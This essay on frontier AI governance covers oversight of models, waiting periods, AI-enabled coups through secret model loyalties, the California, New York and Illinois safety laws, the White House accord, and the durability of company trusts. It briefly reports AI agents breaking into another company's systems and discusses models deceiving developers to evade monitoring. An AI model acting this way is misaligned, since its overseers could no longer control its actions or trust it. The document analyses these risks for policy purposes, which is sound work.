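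People will also do less of the monitoring themselves. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. OpenAI already uses classifiers to inspect every piece of text a model produces, which is more than a human team could read, and to pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. But if the monitor and the model share a fault, the monitor may miss the behaviour it is meant to catch, so staff still need to test it with planted examples and read a sample of what it doesn't flag.

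Anthropic bars a newly trained model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, except on safety research, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The rule targets the loop in which each model helps build the next. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor and wants Congress to require one of 60 to 90 days.

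A 90-day wait would slow the loop far more than a 14-day wait. Anthropic's recent training runs seem to have finished one to two months apart. A 14-day wait would give people time for some tests and still let the company use its newest model for most of that interval. A 90-day wait would be longer than the interval, so the newest model allowed to do research would usually be at least one generation old. This difference helps explain why a company might adopt the two-week wait on its own but ask for a law requiring the longer one.

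The exemption for safety work could also be large. OpenAI's training to help its model remember instructions made the model safer over long sessions, and presumably more useful too. A team that wanted early access could describe a lot of ordinary research as safety work unless someone outside the team decides what qualifies.

Outsiders will see some of this. Apollo's team at OpenAI will test four claims, quoted by thezvi: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These are good claims to test at a company that is automating its research. But Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of OpenAI's embedded assessors can read the company's internal Slack.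 OpenAI's models may be able to read it once they are deployed internally.

### When a few people control the best models

A chief executive who wanted to misuse a frontier AI company today would need help from engineers, security staff and lawyers, any of whom could refuse or tell others. If AI did their jobs, the executive would need far fewer people. Forethought's work on timelines associates the early arrival of advanced AI with a similar danger on a larger scale, because rapid gains in software could then put one company or government far ahead of everyone else.

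*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group could use AI to seize power over a country. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone at an AI developer could train a secret loyalty into a model that armies and governments later rely on. Or a few people could keep the best AI capabilities in hacking, strategy or weapons design for themselves.

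Companies can carry out some of the remedies themselves. They can write rules that forbid their models from helping anyone seize power, and apply those rules to internal versions as well as products. They can have independent experts audit models for hidden loyalties, and secure the training process so that no insider can alter a model unnoticed. They can also share their capabilities with several independent groups and disclose what their models can do and how the companies use them.

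The rule for internal versions would matter most in practice. Researchers often use "helpful-only" models, which lack the public version's refusals, to learn what a model could help a criminal do. An executive could ask the same model for help with almost anything. A company could require two people to approve each use, keep the records in storage that neither can edit, and send a summary to directors who don't report to the chief executive. The tamper-proof records in OpenAI's training guidelines would work here, though OpenAI proposed them for investigating models.

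Other safety measures can make concentration of power worse. OpenAI gave the strongest cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra only to a small group of trusted testers, and in November Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. These decisions protect the public from criminals but widen the gap between what insiders and everyone else can do. Selective access is probably the best compromise. A developer could give the restricted model to outside evaluators, organisations that defend important computer systems and more than one public body, so that no single group has exclusive access.

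Secrecy involves a similar trade-off. McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions by arguing that publishing what drives the acceleration could show rivals how to go faster, which would increase the risk. That may well be right, but such secrecy would also make it hard for outsiders to tell a cautious company from one whose leaders were quietly pulling ahead.

All these remedies share a weakness because the people they restrain would have to adopt them. An executive is more likely to accept a two-person rule now, while nobody is under suspicion, than after AI has given executives more to gain by breaking it.

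### How long do new rules take?

Past cases suggest that companies need weeks to put operating rules in place, months to put new technical systems in place, and most of a year or longer to change who controls the company. Some of the dates below come from announcements, so the work may have started or finished earlier.

| Measure | Start | In place | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safeguards for releasing Astra | First warning, 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 27 days |
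| OpenAI's wider monitoring of training and tests | Link to Hugging Face break-in found, 20 July 2026 | 18 August 2026 | 29 days |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Altman's pledge, 12 September 2026 | 16 November 2026 | 65 days |
| OpenAI's frontier training without live internet | 20 July 2026 | 1 October 2026 | 73 days |
| Anthropic's automated search for ways round its safeguards | Goal set, 19 February 2026 | 6 October 2026 | 229 days |
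| OpenAI's restructuring under the Foundation | Proposal, December 2024 | 28 October 2025 | About 10 months |
| Monzo's move from outsourced to mostly in-house audit | 2018 | 2024 | About six years |

Anthropic's system is a useful case because its timetable was not a response to an accident. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the original goal was to match everything that hundreds of outside participants had found in the company's bug bounties for chemical and biological safeguards. Anthropic was only moderately confident that it would succeed, but it finished almost three months early.

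OpenAI made its fastest changes after a crisis, and it could move quickly partly because it had stopped the work those changes applied to. In mid-August, a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still waiting for secure environments. A rule can also be in place without working well. In October, METR and Redwood Research published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's monitoring. The embedded assessors arrived in about nine weeks because OpenAI narrowed what it had promised them.

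Within a few months, a developer could realistically write an internal-use policy, start notifying its board of each internal deployment, and keep tamper-proof logs. It could also require two people to approve the use of helpful-only models, adopt a waiting period, and name the staff who may stop a run. None of these steps requires a new charter or a new profession. Building a team of auditors who understand frontier training would take longer. A new ownership structure, or a structure that removes the chief executive's final authority over safety decisions, probably can't be ready by 2027 unless work on it has already begun.

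### Is it too late on a very short timeline?

Someone who expects automated research in 2027 might reply that a company's governance is, in practice, already fixed. The founders' control of Anthropic is built into its shares. Most of the directors and executives who will make the decisions are now in their posts, and competition pushes them to automate. Forethought's scenario for 2027 assumes that one of the current leading companies will very likely be ahead, in a world much like today's.

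This is largely right about who will make the decisions, but not about how they will make them. Between late July and early November 2026, OpenAI widened its monitoring, took frontier training off the live internet and required an approved safety case for every research job with an agent, all under the same chief executive. If a company began work on 1 December 2026 and took as long as the slowest of the technical measures above, it would finish in mid-July 2027. That may be too late if research is automated early that year, but forecasts are far too imprecise to justify not trying.

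The objection is stronger against rules that take a decision away from a company's leaders, which none of the 2026 changes did. Executives introduced most of those changes to fix a danger they could see, and they could drop a rule they adopted in a month just as quickly, perhaps just when a rival seemed about to finish automating its own research. A large developer can make this harder by writing the rule into its published safety framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow. The company could still amend the framework, but it would have to do so publicly.

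## Do company safety rules lead to law or delay it?

Developers were writing safety frameworks more than two years before any American state required them, and California can now punish a large developer for breaking its own. The companies may have tried out a practice that legislators then made compulsory, or their rules may have taken the place of stricter ones that legislators would otherwise have passed.

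### How a promise became a legal duty

METR proposed frontier safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit of governments and developers, sixteen companies promised to publish their own, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found twelve published policies by December 2025. All twelve described some form of accountability, but only nine set capability thresholds and only eight stated conditions for halting development.

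California's legislators gave this uneven record as a reason to act. The opening findings of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), describe frameworks as an "industry best practice" among the major developers, but add that not all developers report enough to protect the public. The act therefore requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The requirement to comply made the biggest difference, because a company that ignored its framework had previously risked little more than embarrassment. Since 1 January 2026, the state's attorney general has been able to sue such a company for up to $1 million per violation.

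The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Governor Gavin Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, and two have followed it closely. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, repeats the duty almost word for word. But California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject in its framework, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A vague framework should therefore be easier to challenge in New York.

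Illinois went back to California's wording in its own act, SB 315, and added a compulsory outside audit. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records that a senator filed the first floor amendment on 11 May 2026 and that both chambers had passed the bill by 29 May, with votes of 52–5 and 110–0. Using a template that two large states had already adopted probably helped the bill move quickly.

Amendments cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York also cut its maximum fines by 90%, leaving them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. Illinois uses the same lower figures. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3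 billion, which works out to about $1 million every 16 minutes.

Fines this small won't deter a large developer, but a lawsuit could still embarrass it and alarm investors. Directors also face some personal legal risk. *Corporate Governance 2026* (Fontenot, Broder and colleagues, 2026) explains that directors are normally liable for a company's violations only if they took part in the wrongdoing or completely neglected their duty to supervise. A statute that lists what the company must do makes such neglect easier to prove.

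The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the companies behind the most capable models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet them. As METR quotes it, the code requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. SB 53, by contrast, lets the company choose its thresholds. The AI Act also allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue, which would be nearly $1 billion for Anthropic at its early 2026 revenue rate.

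### What the laws require inside a company

The three state laws define catastrophic risk the same way and cover the same large developers, but they differ in how much they regulate a company's decisions.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Responsibility | Company describes its internal governance | Same, and it names contacts for the state | Same as California; auditors assess whether it has appointed and empowered senior staff |
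| Risks from internal use | Summary to the state, normally every three months | Same | Same |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the company to tell an authority within 24 hours. The EU code gives signatories two to 15 days to report serious incidents, depending on the harm. It is also more specific about responsibility, because signatories must decide who oversees, manages and monitors severe risks, and who checks that the controls work.

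None of the state laws takes the final decision away from the chief executive. A company could comply by accurately describing a process in which the chief executive hears everyone's advice and may ignore it. The laws make it harder to hide such a process and risky to publish one process but follow another.

The definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so the company may have had no duty to report the break-in as a critical safety incident. On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered a state agency to recommend within two months whether reporting should cover loss of control more broadly.

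The Illinois audit is the most demanding of these duties. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors may see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Faculty, might not qualify as an auditor because its parent company has business ties to Anthropic.

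But the auditors will mainly check whether a company followed a framework it wrote itself, and the audits don't start until 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the delay gives developers time to build compliance programmes. If AI research is automated in 2027, the first compulsory audit will come too late to influence it.

### The case that company rules delay the law

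Critics call it safety-washing when a company uses limited safety measures to look safer than it is. Their case against self-governance also applies to sincere companies, because a developer with a published framework, a safety committee and outside evaluators looks as if someone is already supervising it. Voters worry less, and legislators turn to other problems. Opponents of a bill can argue that it would duplicate what responsible companies already do. This argument becomes more persuasive the more conscientious the company is, even though that company's conduct is no evidence of how the least careful developer behaves or of what the company itself will do when its finances change.

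Companies shape the content of a law before it is written, because they know the technology better than legislators do and their existing practice sets the standard for what seems reasonable. State laws now require developers to have a safety framework but leave most of its content to them, so a company that never commits to halting development can't be held to that commitment.

Fines for broken promises also give companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic removed its pledge to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. It cited competition, and the timing may be a coincidence. But a lawyer advising any developer would now have to point out that an ambitious promise creates a legal risk that a modest one doesn't. A company can also keep two safety frameworks, as OpenAI does with its Frontier Governance Framework and its Preparedness Framework.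 If only the first counts as its statutory framework, breaking a promise in the second may carry no penalty.

The drafting history gives the critics more support. The version of SB 53 that LegiPlex summarises required annual independent audits. Before passing the bill, legislators dropped that requirement, narrowed the definition of some incidents, and made companies' assessments of internal use confidential. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the weaker final text of the New York law partly to pressure from the technology industry.

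Under another bill from the Illinois General Assembly, a developer would have counted as complying with one provision if it had written its own safety protocol and either accepted the EU's requirements or made a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Michael Hiltzik, a columnist at the Los Angeles Times, calls the regulation that big AI companies have proposed "tantamount to self-regulation".

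### SB 1047 and the limits of the companies' support

If the critics are right, companies will welcome voluntary rules and resist binding versions of the same rules. The record on SB 1047 fits this prediction fairly well. The bill would have required large developers to write and follow a safety protocol, undergo independent audits and be able to shut their models down. Google, Meta and OpenAI had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and within about three months all three were opposing the bill. OpenAI argued that Congress, rather than individual states, should regulate frontier models.

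Anthropic took a different position, cautiously supporting the bill even though it would have had to obey the law. It had first asked legislators to concentrate on penalties after harm occurred instead of detailed rules beforehand. After they made some of the changes it requested, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

The companies' defence is that SB 1047 would have required much more than they had agreed to do. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53, so a company could publish a framework and object to SB 1047's liability or shutdown provisions without contradicting itself.

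The veto is also poor evidence that company rules delayed the law. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), Newsom objected that the bill set strict standards by model size without properly considering whether companies used the models in high-risk settings. He didn't argue that voluntary frameworks made a law unnecessary. He may have had unstated reasons, and the companies' opposition probably made a veto easier.

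### California's laws on AI auditors

In September 2026, OpenAI supported two bills before it was clear how much they would cost the company. Newsom signed both on 9 September. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with Californian law to join a state register, and from 2029 it will be illegal to carry out these audits without registering. Auditors can't review their own earlier work, or anything they were responsible for at the company within the previous year. SB 813 adds an optional, higher tier of state-approved auditors, known as independent verification organisations.

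Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that a company sued for harm caused by its model can show the court that it had an audit under SB 813. The audit would be relevant to the case but would not decide it. This arrangement is attractive to a large developer because the audit is optional and may give it some protection in court.

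Even so, the laws could make compulsory audits more practical. Illinois will need qualified auditors in 2028, and legislators elsewhere will find it easier to require audits once a register of auditors exists. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argued in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that the industry can't be left to "grade its own homework". OpenAI's support went against part of its own industry. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because it expected them to create a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still developing.

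Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom moved some of their deadlines forward by about a year. He also asked for recommendations on placing approved auditors inside frontier developers and on a government-verifiable "kill switch" for models. A company that supported the bills because they looked harmless may end up with much stricter rules.

OpenAI answers the charge of safety-washing by saying that it also wants binding rules. On the day Newsom signed the laws, it urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements. The significance of that request depends on what text OpenAI would accept. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a weak national statute could leave the public with less protection than the states provide now.

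### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company is to:

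- monitor what its models can do, and how well they are aligned, during training and deployment;
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
- have an independent outsider assess the controls;
- appoint an independent committee of the board to receive the findings and see that managers fix any problems.

As written, the accord is stricter than SB 53, which requires neither an outside assessment nor an independent board committee. It would probably change most at Meta and xAI, which scored poorly on governance in the Future of Life Institute's index. But nobody can fine a company for ignoring it. The signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, and they will develop the standards themselves.

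Trump said the companies understood that they had to "self-police", according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*, and called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is a strong example for critics who argue that company rules delay law. The president and the industry responded to public alarm with a promise that no court can enforce, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other companies' systems.

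Mark Zuckerberg replied that it was a significant step for every major American lab to commit to several layers of audit and review, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The accord acknowledges that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" in future. The companies can also fairly argue that a binding federal law was unlikely with or without the accord, since Trump said on the day of the signing that the United States should not "stifle" AI with restrictions. The accord also did not stop California, where Newsom signed a law the next day that limits employers' use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss staff.

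State law could give parts of the accord some legal force. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If a company claimed an independent assessment that never took place, California's attorney general could probably sue. A company that wrote the four layers into the framework SB 53 requires would have to follow them. It would be a good sign if the signatories did this without waiting for Congress.

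### What evidence would settle the question?

The state laws took much of their content from company practice, but the published record doesn't show whether they arrived sooner as a result. Demand for regulation also existed outside the companies. SB 1047 reached the governor's desk in 2024, when few companies had frameworks, and a California Legislature document lists advocacy groups, not developers, as the sponsors of SB 53.

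The laws concentrate on frameworks and reporting, which companies already had, and leave boards and share structures alone. This pattern also does little to show whether company rules lead to law or delay it, because either of two explanations would predict it. Legislators may have begun with what companies had shown to be workable, or companies may have accepted only the rules that burdened them little.

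Company positions on particular clauses would be more informative. A developer that already pays for outside assessments should support a law that requires them, with penalties for noncompliance and a standard the company doesn't choose. If it supports regulation in general but lobbies against that clause, the critics' account becomes more plausible. Legislators' explanations would also help. In SB 53's findings, company practice is the basis for a law. If members of Congress begin citing the White House accord as a reason to vote against a law, that would be direct evidence of delay.

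Another test is whether legislators require more than companies already do. Illinois did when it required annual audits, less than a year after California had dropped them. This is the best evidence so far that a weak first law can lead to a stronger one, though Illinois has not yet enforced its law. On balance, company rules seem to have made state laws easier to write and pass, but also to have narrowed them and lowered the penalties for breaking them. The federal evidence is less encouraging, because the accord is the only measure the president and the main developers have agreed on.

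### Why the answer matters more on longer timelines

Suppose, with invented figures, that frontier AI causes 10 units of expected harm a year with no rules, 8 with company rules and 4 under a binding law. Without company rules, legislators would pass the law after four years. Company rules would either shorten that wait to two years or lengthen it to eight. The table gives the total expected harm before transformative AI arrives.

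| | Arrives in 2 years | Arrives in 6 years | Arrives in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No company rules | 20 | 48 | 64 |
| Company rules bring the law forward | 16 | 32 | 48 |
| Company rules delay the law | 16 | 48 | 72 |

If transformative AI is two years away, it doesn't matter whether company rules lead to law or delay it, because the law would come too late either way and the rules do some good in the meantime. At six years, a delay cancels out that benefit, and at ten, it makes company rules worse than having none. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2027 can therefore support self-governance without knowing whether it delays law, but someone who expects it in the late 2030s can't.

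The benefit of an early law can also disappear if the law is weak and stays weak. If the law that arrives after two years leaves 6 units of harm a year instead of 4, the total over ten years is 64, the same as with no company rules. So it matters whether legislators can improve a law after passing it. From 2027, a Californian department must recommend each year whether to update the act's main definitions. A new office in New York, which developers will fund, must report every year from 2028 and may recommend changes to the act.

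## What lasts if transformative AI is ten or more years away?

If transformative AI arrives in 2036 or later, a safety rule that a company adopts today will help only if the company is still among the leaders, its staff still want to apply the rule, and its owners have not changed it. Toby Ord's March 2026 essay for Forethought gives reasons to doubt that all of this will stay the same.

If transformative AI arrives in 2028, Ord expects roughly the same companies and technologies as today, and probably the same American president. By 2035, export controls may have pushed China into building a better chip industry than the West's, or China may have invaded Taiwan and cut off the West's main supply of chips. Unemployment may have passed 10%, which would change what voters want from regulation. A financial bubble may have burst and ruined today's leading AI companies. People who warn about catastrophe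 may have lost their influence because nothing transformative happened for so long. Ord doesn't predict any one of these events, but large language models didn't exist nine years before he wrote, and the next nine years are long enough for several surprises.

Lifland and colleagues think companies will probably automate AI research in 2027. If it takes a decade longer, the cause may be a crash, a war, strict regulation or a technical dead end, most of which would also hurt today's companies. Someone planning for 2036 should therefore expect more upheaval than in ten ordinary years.

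Ord advises people who take long timelines seriously to be less willing to compromise their values to please the current leaders of companies and governments. This applies to outside evaluators. Letting a company veto parts of a report in exchange for access may be worthwhile if the decisive models arrive next year. Over ten years, an evaluator will probably lose that access but could still be known for publishing only what clients allow.

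### How work at one company loses its value

A company can lose its lead. In early 2017, DeepMind was probably the best-known AI developer in the world, because its program AlphaGo had beaten a Go champion the year before. OpenAI was a small non-profit, and Anthropic and xAI did not exist. Someone who spent the next few years improving DeepMind's internal rules would have had no say over ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022.

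Today's leaders could fall behind just as quickly. According to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, five customers provided a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the company warns investors that its growth may slow or stop. thezvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic must pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion for computing, however much it uses. If demand fell, these bills could force Anthropic to merge with a larger company, which would bring its own rules.

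A company that is falling behind also has more reason to relax rules that are still in force. In La Nación, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University asks whether Anthropic and OpenAI will rethink their models' guardrails as Chinese competitors offer models that answer almost anything.

The people who make a rule work can also leave. Most of OpenAI's original founders have left, as newmoney notes, while all seven of Anthropic's remain. But of the five trustees Anthropic announced for its trust in 2023, only Neil "Buddy" Shah was still serving in late October 2026, when Lichtenberg listed the members. The trust keeps its legal powers when its members change, but the trustees' willingness to use those powers depends on who they are. Similarly, Dario Amodei's promise to take as long as safety requires, made on the day of the stock market listing and quoted in Hindustan Times, does not bind his successor.

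Owners can change the rules or refuse to make them. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board but never disclosed its members. DeepMind's leaders thought no single company should control such powerful technology, but Google refused them legal independence and in 2023 merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. xAI gave up its public benefit status after little more than a year, while its owner, Elon Musk, was suing OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its mission.

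OpenAI's current rules could change too. If OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation, a critic quoted in Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify their 2025 agreement.

These risks compound quickly. As an invented example, suppose that each year a company has a 10% chance of losing its lead, a 5% chance of losing the people who make a rule work, and a 5% chance that its owners scrap the rule. The chance that the rule still matters after *n* years is (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95)ⁿ.

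| | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule at one company | 66% | 35% | 12% |
| The same rule, if owners can't repeal it | 73% | 46% | 21% |
| The same rule, if each new leader copies it | 81% | 60% | 36% |

In this example, a rule that other companies copy is more likely to last than one that nobody can repeal, because the largest risk is that the company loses its lead. In reality, the three risks tend to occur together, since a company that falls behind also loses staff and attracts new owners. The chance of escaping all three is therefore probably somewhat higher than the table shows.

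### What happens when Anthropic's founders leave?

The founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of the general vote. According to Lichtenberg, it ends after Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Libnanews adds that a further 450 days must pass before Anthropic takes the share back for nothing. If that is right, the share could survive for about 18 months after the fifth founder leaves.

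How likely this is depends heavily on the timeline. If each founder independently has a 10% chance of leaving each year, the chance that fewer than three remain is about 0.4% after two years and 54% after ten. If the yearly chance is 5%, the ten-year figure falls to 10%. None of the seven has left in more than five years, which favours the lower rate, but they are close colleagues and might leave together after a serious disagreement.

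The founders' control could become more concentrated before it ends. Four of them must now agree on how to use the share. If a decision takes only a majority of the founders who remain, two people could direct the share once three founders were left, and those two might be Dario and Daniela Amodei.

The trust's position should improve when the founders go. Its share doesn't expire, but the employees' Class E shares end when the founders' share does, as thezvi explains. Any power that founders and employees have to overrule the trust together would end then too. Ordinary stockholders would elect the three directors whom the founders now choose. The trust would keep its own three seats and would probably find it easier to fill the seventh, because the founders would no longer dominate the nominating committee. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. People who take long timelines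 seriously have good reason to care who the trustees are and how they choose their successors, even if the founders can outmanoeuvre the trustees today.

According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, Anthropic's directors will also move to three-year terms once the Class F share is gone. They will be split into three groups of similar size, so only about a third of the seats will come up for election each year. Delaware law normally lets stockholders remove directors of such a board only for misconduct or another good cause. Someone who bought most of the ordinary shares might need three annual meetings to fill the stockholders' three seats, and would still not control a majority of the board.

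Many companies once used staggered board terms to discourage hostile takeovers. Anthropic has often worried about AI falling into the wrong hands, so it has a reason to want staggered terms. But they would also protect directors who had become complacent. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, Anthropic warns investors that its structure could make it harder to remove directors or complete a merger.

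Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone with no commitment to its mission gets the trust's share. The company's directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. This protection is weak because the new holder would choose at least three of the directors, who could probably comply with the loose duty to balance interests while ignoring the mission. The trust can't sell its share, as La Nación reports, so someone would presumably have to change or dissolve the trust before the share could be transferred.

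### Evidence from companies owned by foundations

No AI company has had a trust long enough to show whether one lasts, but older industries have similar structures. In northern Europe, some founders left control of their companies to foundations, which have no owners and often have a charter that requires them to keep the business going. The Carlsberg Foundation dates from 1876 and still controls the brewer. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of the capital of the drug company Novo Nordisk but about 77% of the votes.

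*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that Danish companies owned by foundations changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other Danish companies. Advocates of foundation ownership often quote a survival rate of about 60% over 40 years, against about 10% for conventional companies. This stability doesn't seem to have hurt their financial performance much, since *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange did no worse than other listed companies.

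The gap in survival probably overstates what foundations achieve. Founders tend to give foundations companies that are already successful and likely to last anyway. Many ordinary companies disappear from the records because a competitor buys them, while a foundation's charter often forbids a sale. Such a sale may be a good result for everyone involved. Danish tax law and official supervision of foundations may also help in ways that an American trust can't copy.

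Survival is also the wrong measure for a safety trust. Carlsberg's foundation funds science with money from beer, so its purpose and the company's profits mostly align. Anthropic's trust would matter most when its purpose and the company's profits conflict, and a company can survive for a century without facing such a conflict.

*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021) is more useful on this point because Hansmann and Thomsen compared foundations with each other. They studied 113 Danish companies between 2003 and 2008 and measured how separate each foundation's board was from the company's managers, for example by having different members. Companies whose foundations were more separate were more profitable. The study can't prove that separation caused the profits, and it didn't measure safety. Still, a board separate enough to judge managers on profit may also be better able to judge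 them on other things. At OpenAI, most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so there is little separation by this measure.

Carlsberg's history suggests that a lasting governance structure should protect voting control but leave rules about money open to change. Its foundation's charter used to require ownership of at least 51% of the shares, which limited how much money the brewer could raise by issuing new ones. In 2007, the foundation changed the charter to require a majority of the votes but only a quarter of the capital, and in 2008 Carlsberg joined a takeover of the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle. The way the foundation's directors are chosen also matters. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters appoints them, which makes it harder for one group of insiders to keep appointing its friends, whereas Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors.

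A foundation can also act forcefully after decades of quiet. In October 2025, the Novo Nordisk Foundation fell out with the drug company's board over how quickly to replace its members, and the chair and six other directors announced that they would leave. The foundation prevailed because it held most of the votes and its own chair, who had once run the company, was ready to take over. The case shows that such an owner can replace a board, but the company was losing ground to a competitor, so it is unclear whether a foundation would do the same to slow a profitable product.

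### How easily can a listed company drop its public purpose?

Public benefit status is easier to change than a foundation's charter. Since 2020, Delaware has let a company adopt or drop the status with approval from its board and a simple majority of the votes, down from two-thirds. Unless Anthropic's charter requires more, the founders and four directors could end its public benefit status. Once the founders no longer hold their share of the votes, the board and ordinary stockholders would decide.

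Some listed companies have adopted formal social commitments, and others have dropped them. La Nación mentions the software company Veeva Systems, which listed as an ordinary corporation in 2013 and became a public benefit corporation in 2021. Its stockholders overwhelmingly approved the change, so investors don't always resist. The online marketplace Etsy listed in 2015 with B Corp certification, a private label for companies that meet social and environmental standards. To keep the label, Etsy would have had to become a public benefit corporation. It let the label lapse in 2017, after activist investors had pressed for higher profits and the board had replaced the chief executive.

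These cases are weak evidence about a frontier developer. Few listed companies have public benefit status, and all of them are far smaller than Anthropic. Veeva gave up little by adopting it, because selling software to drug companies seldom conflicts with the public interest. Etsy's decision may be the better guide to what happens when investors are unhappy, although its investors, unlike Anthropic's, could vote the directors out.

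### When a structure lasts too long

A governance structure that protects good leaders from pressure protects bad ones just as well. The Straits Times gives the example of Meta, which for years resisted shareholders' attempts to raise children's safety at its annual meetings. Mark Zuckerberg had enough votes to ignore the shareholders, though they may have been right. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve those concerns.

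Early results can make founder control look better than it is. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies with several classes of shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years after listing. Three years is too short to show what happens when a founder loses touch. *The Life Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, by Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, found that investors value such companies more highly than others at listing, but this premium fades as the companies age.

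Outside officials can also preserve a structure that its own trustees want to change. In 2002, the charitable trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey planned to sell its stake to diversify its investments, and Hershey's shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30. Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court because he feared the sale would hurt the local community. The trustees abandoned the sale, and the shares fell back to $65. Klick and Sitkoff (2008) estimated that keeping the old arrangement cost the trust, which supports a school for poor children, about $850 million. People who care more about the town than the trust's wealth may think the attorney general was right. Still, it is risky to rely on the attorneys general to keep OpenAI's structure in place, because they may have aims of their own.

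This balance matters little if transformative AI arrives in 2027, because a bad structure would have no time to become outdated. Over ten years or more, a company could protect its aim and its overseers' independence while making the details easier to revise. For example, it could have an independent body review the structure every five years and require both that body and the trustees to approve any change. Anthropic's founders' share ends if enough founders leave, or after certain other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, according to Libnanews. Otherwise, it could last for decades under people who had stopped paying attention to safety.

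### What can move to another company?

Work inside one company keeps more of its value if somebody can carry it elsewhere.

| Product of the work | If the company loses its lead | If the staff leave | If the owners change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trust's right to appoint directors | Loses most of its value | Survives | May end |
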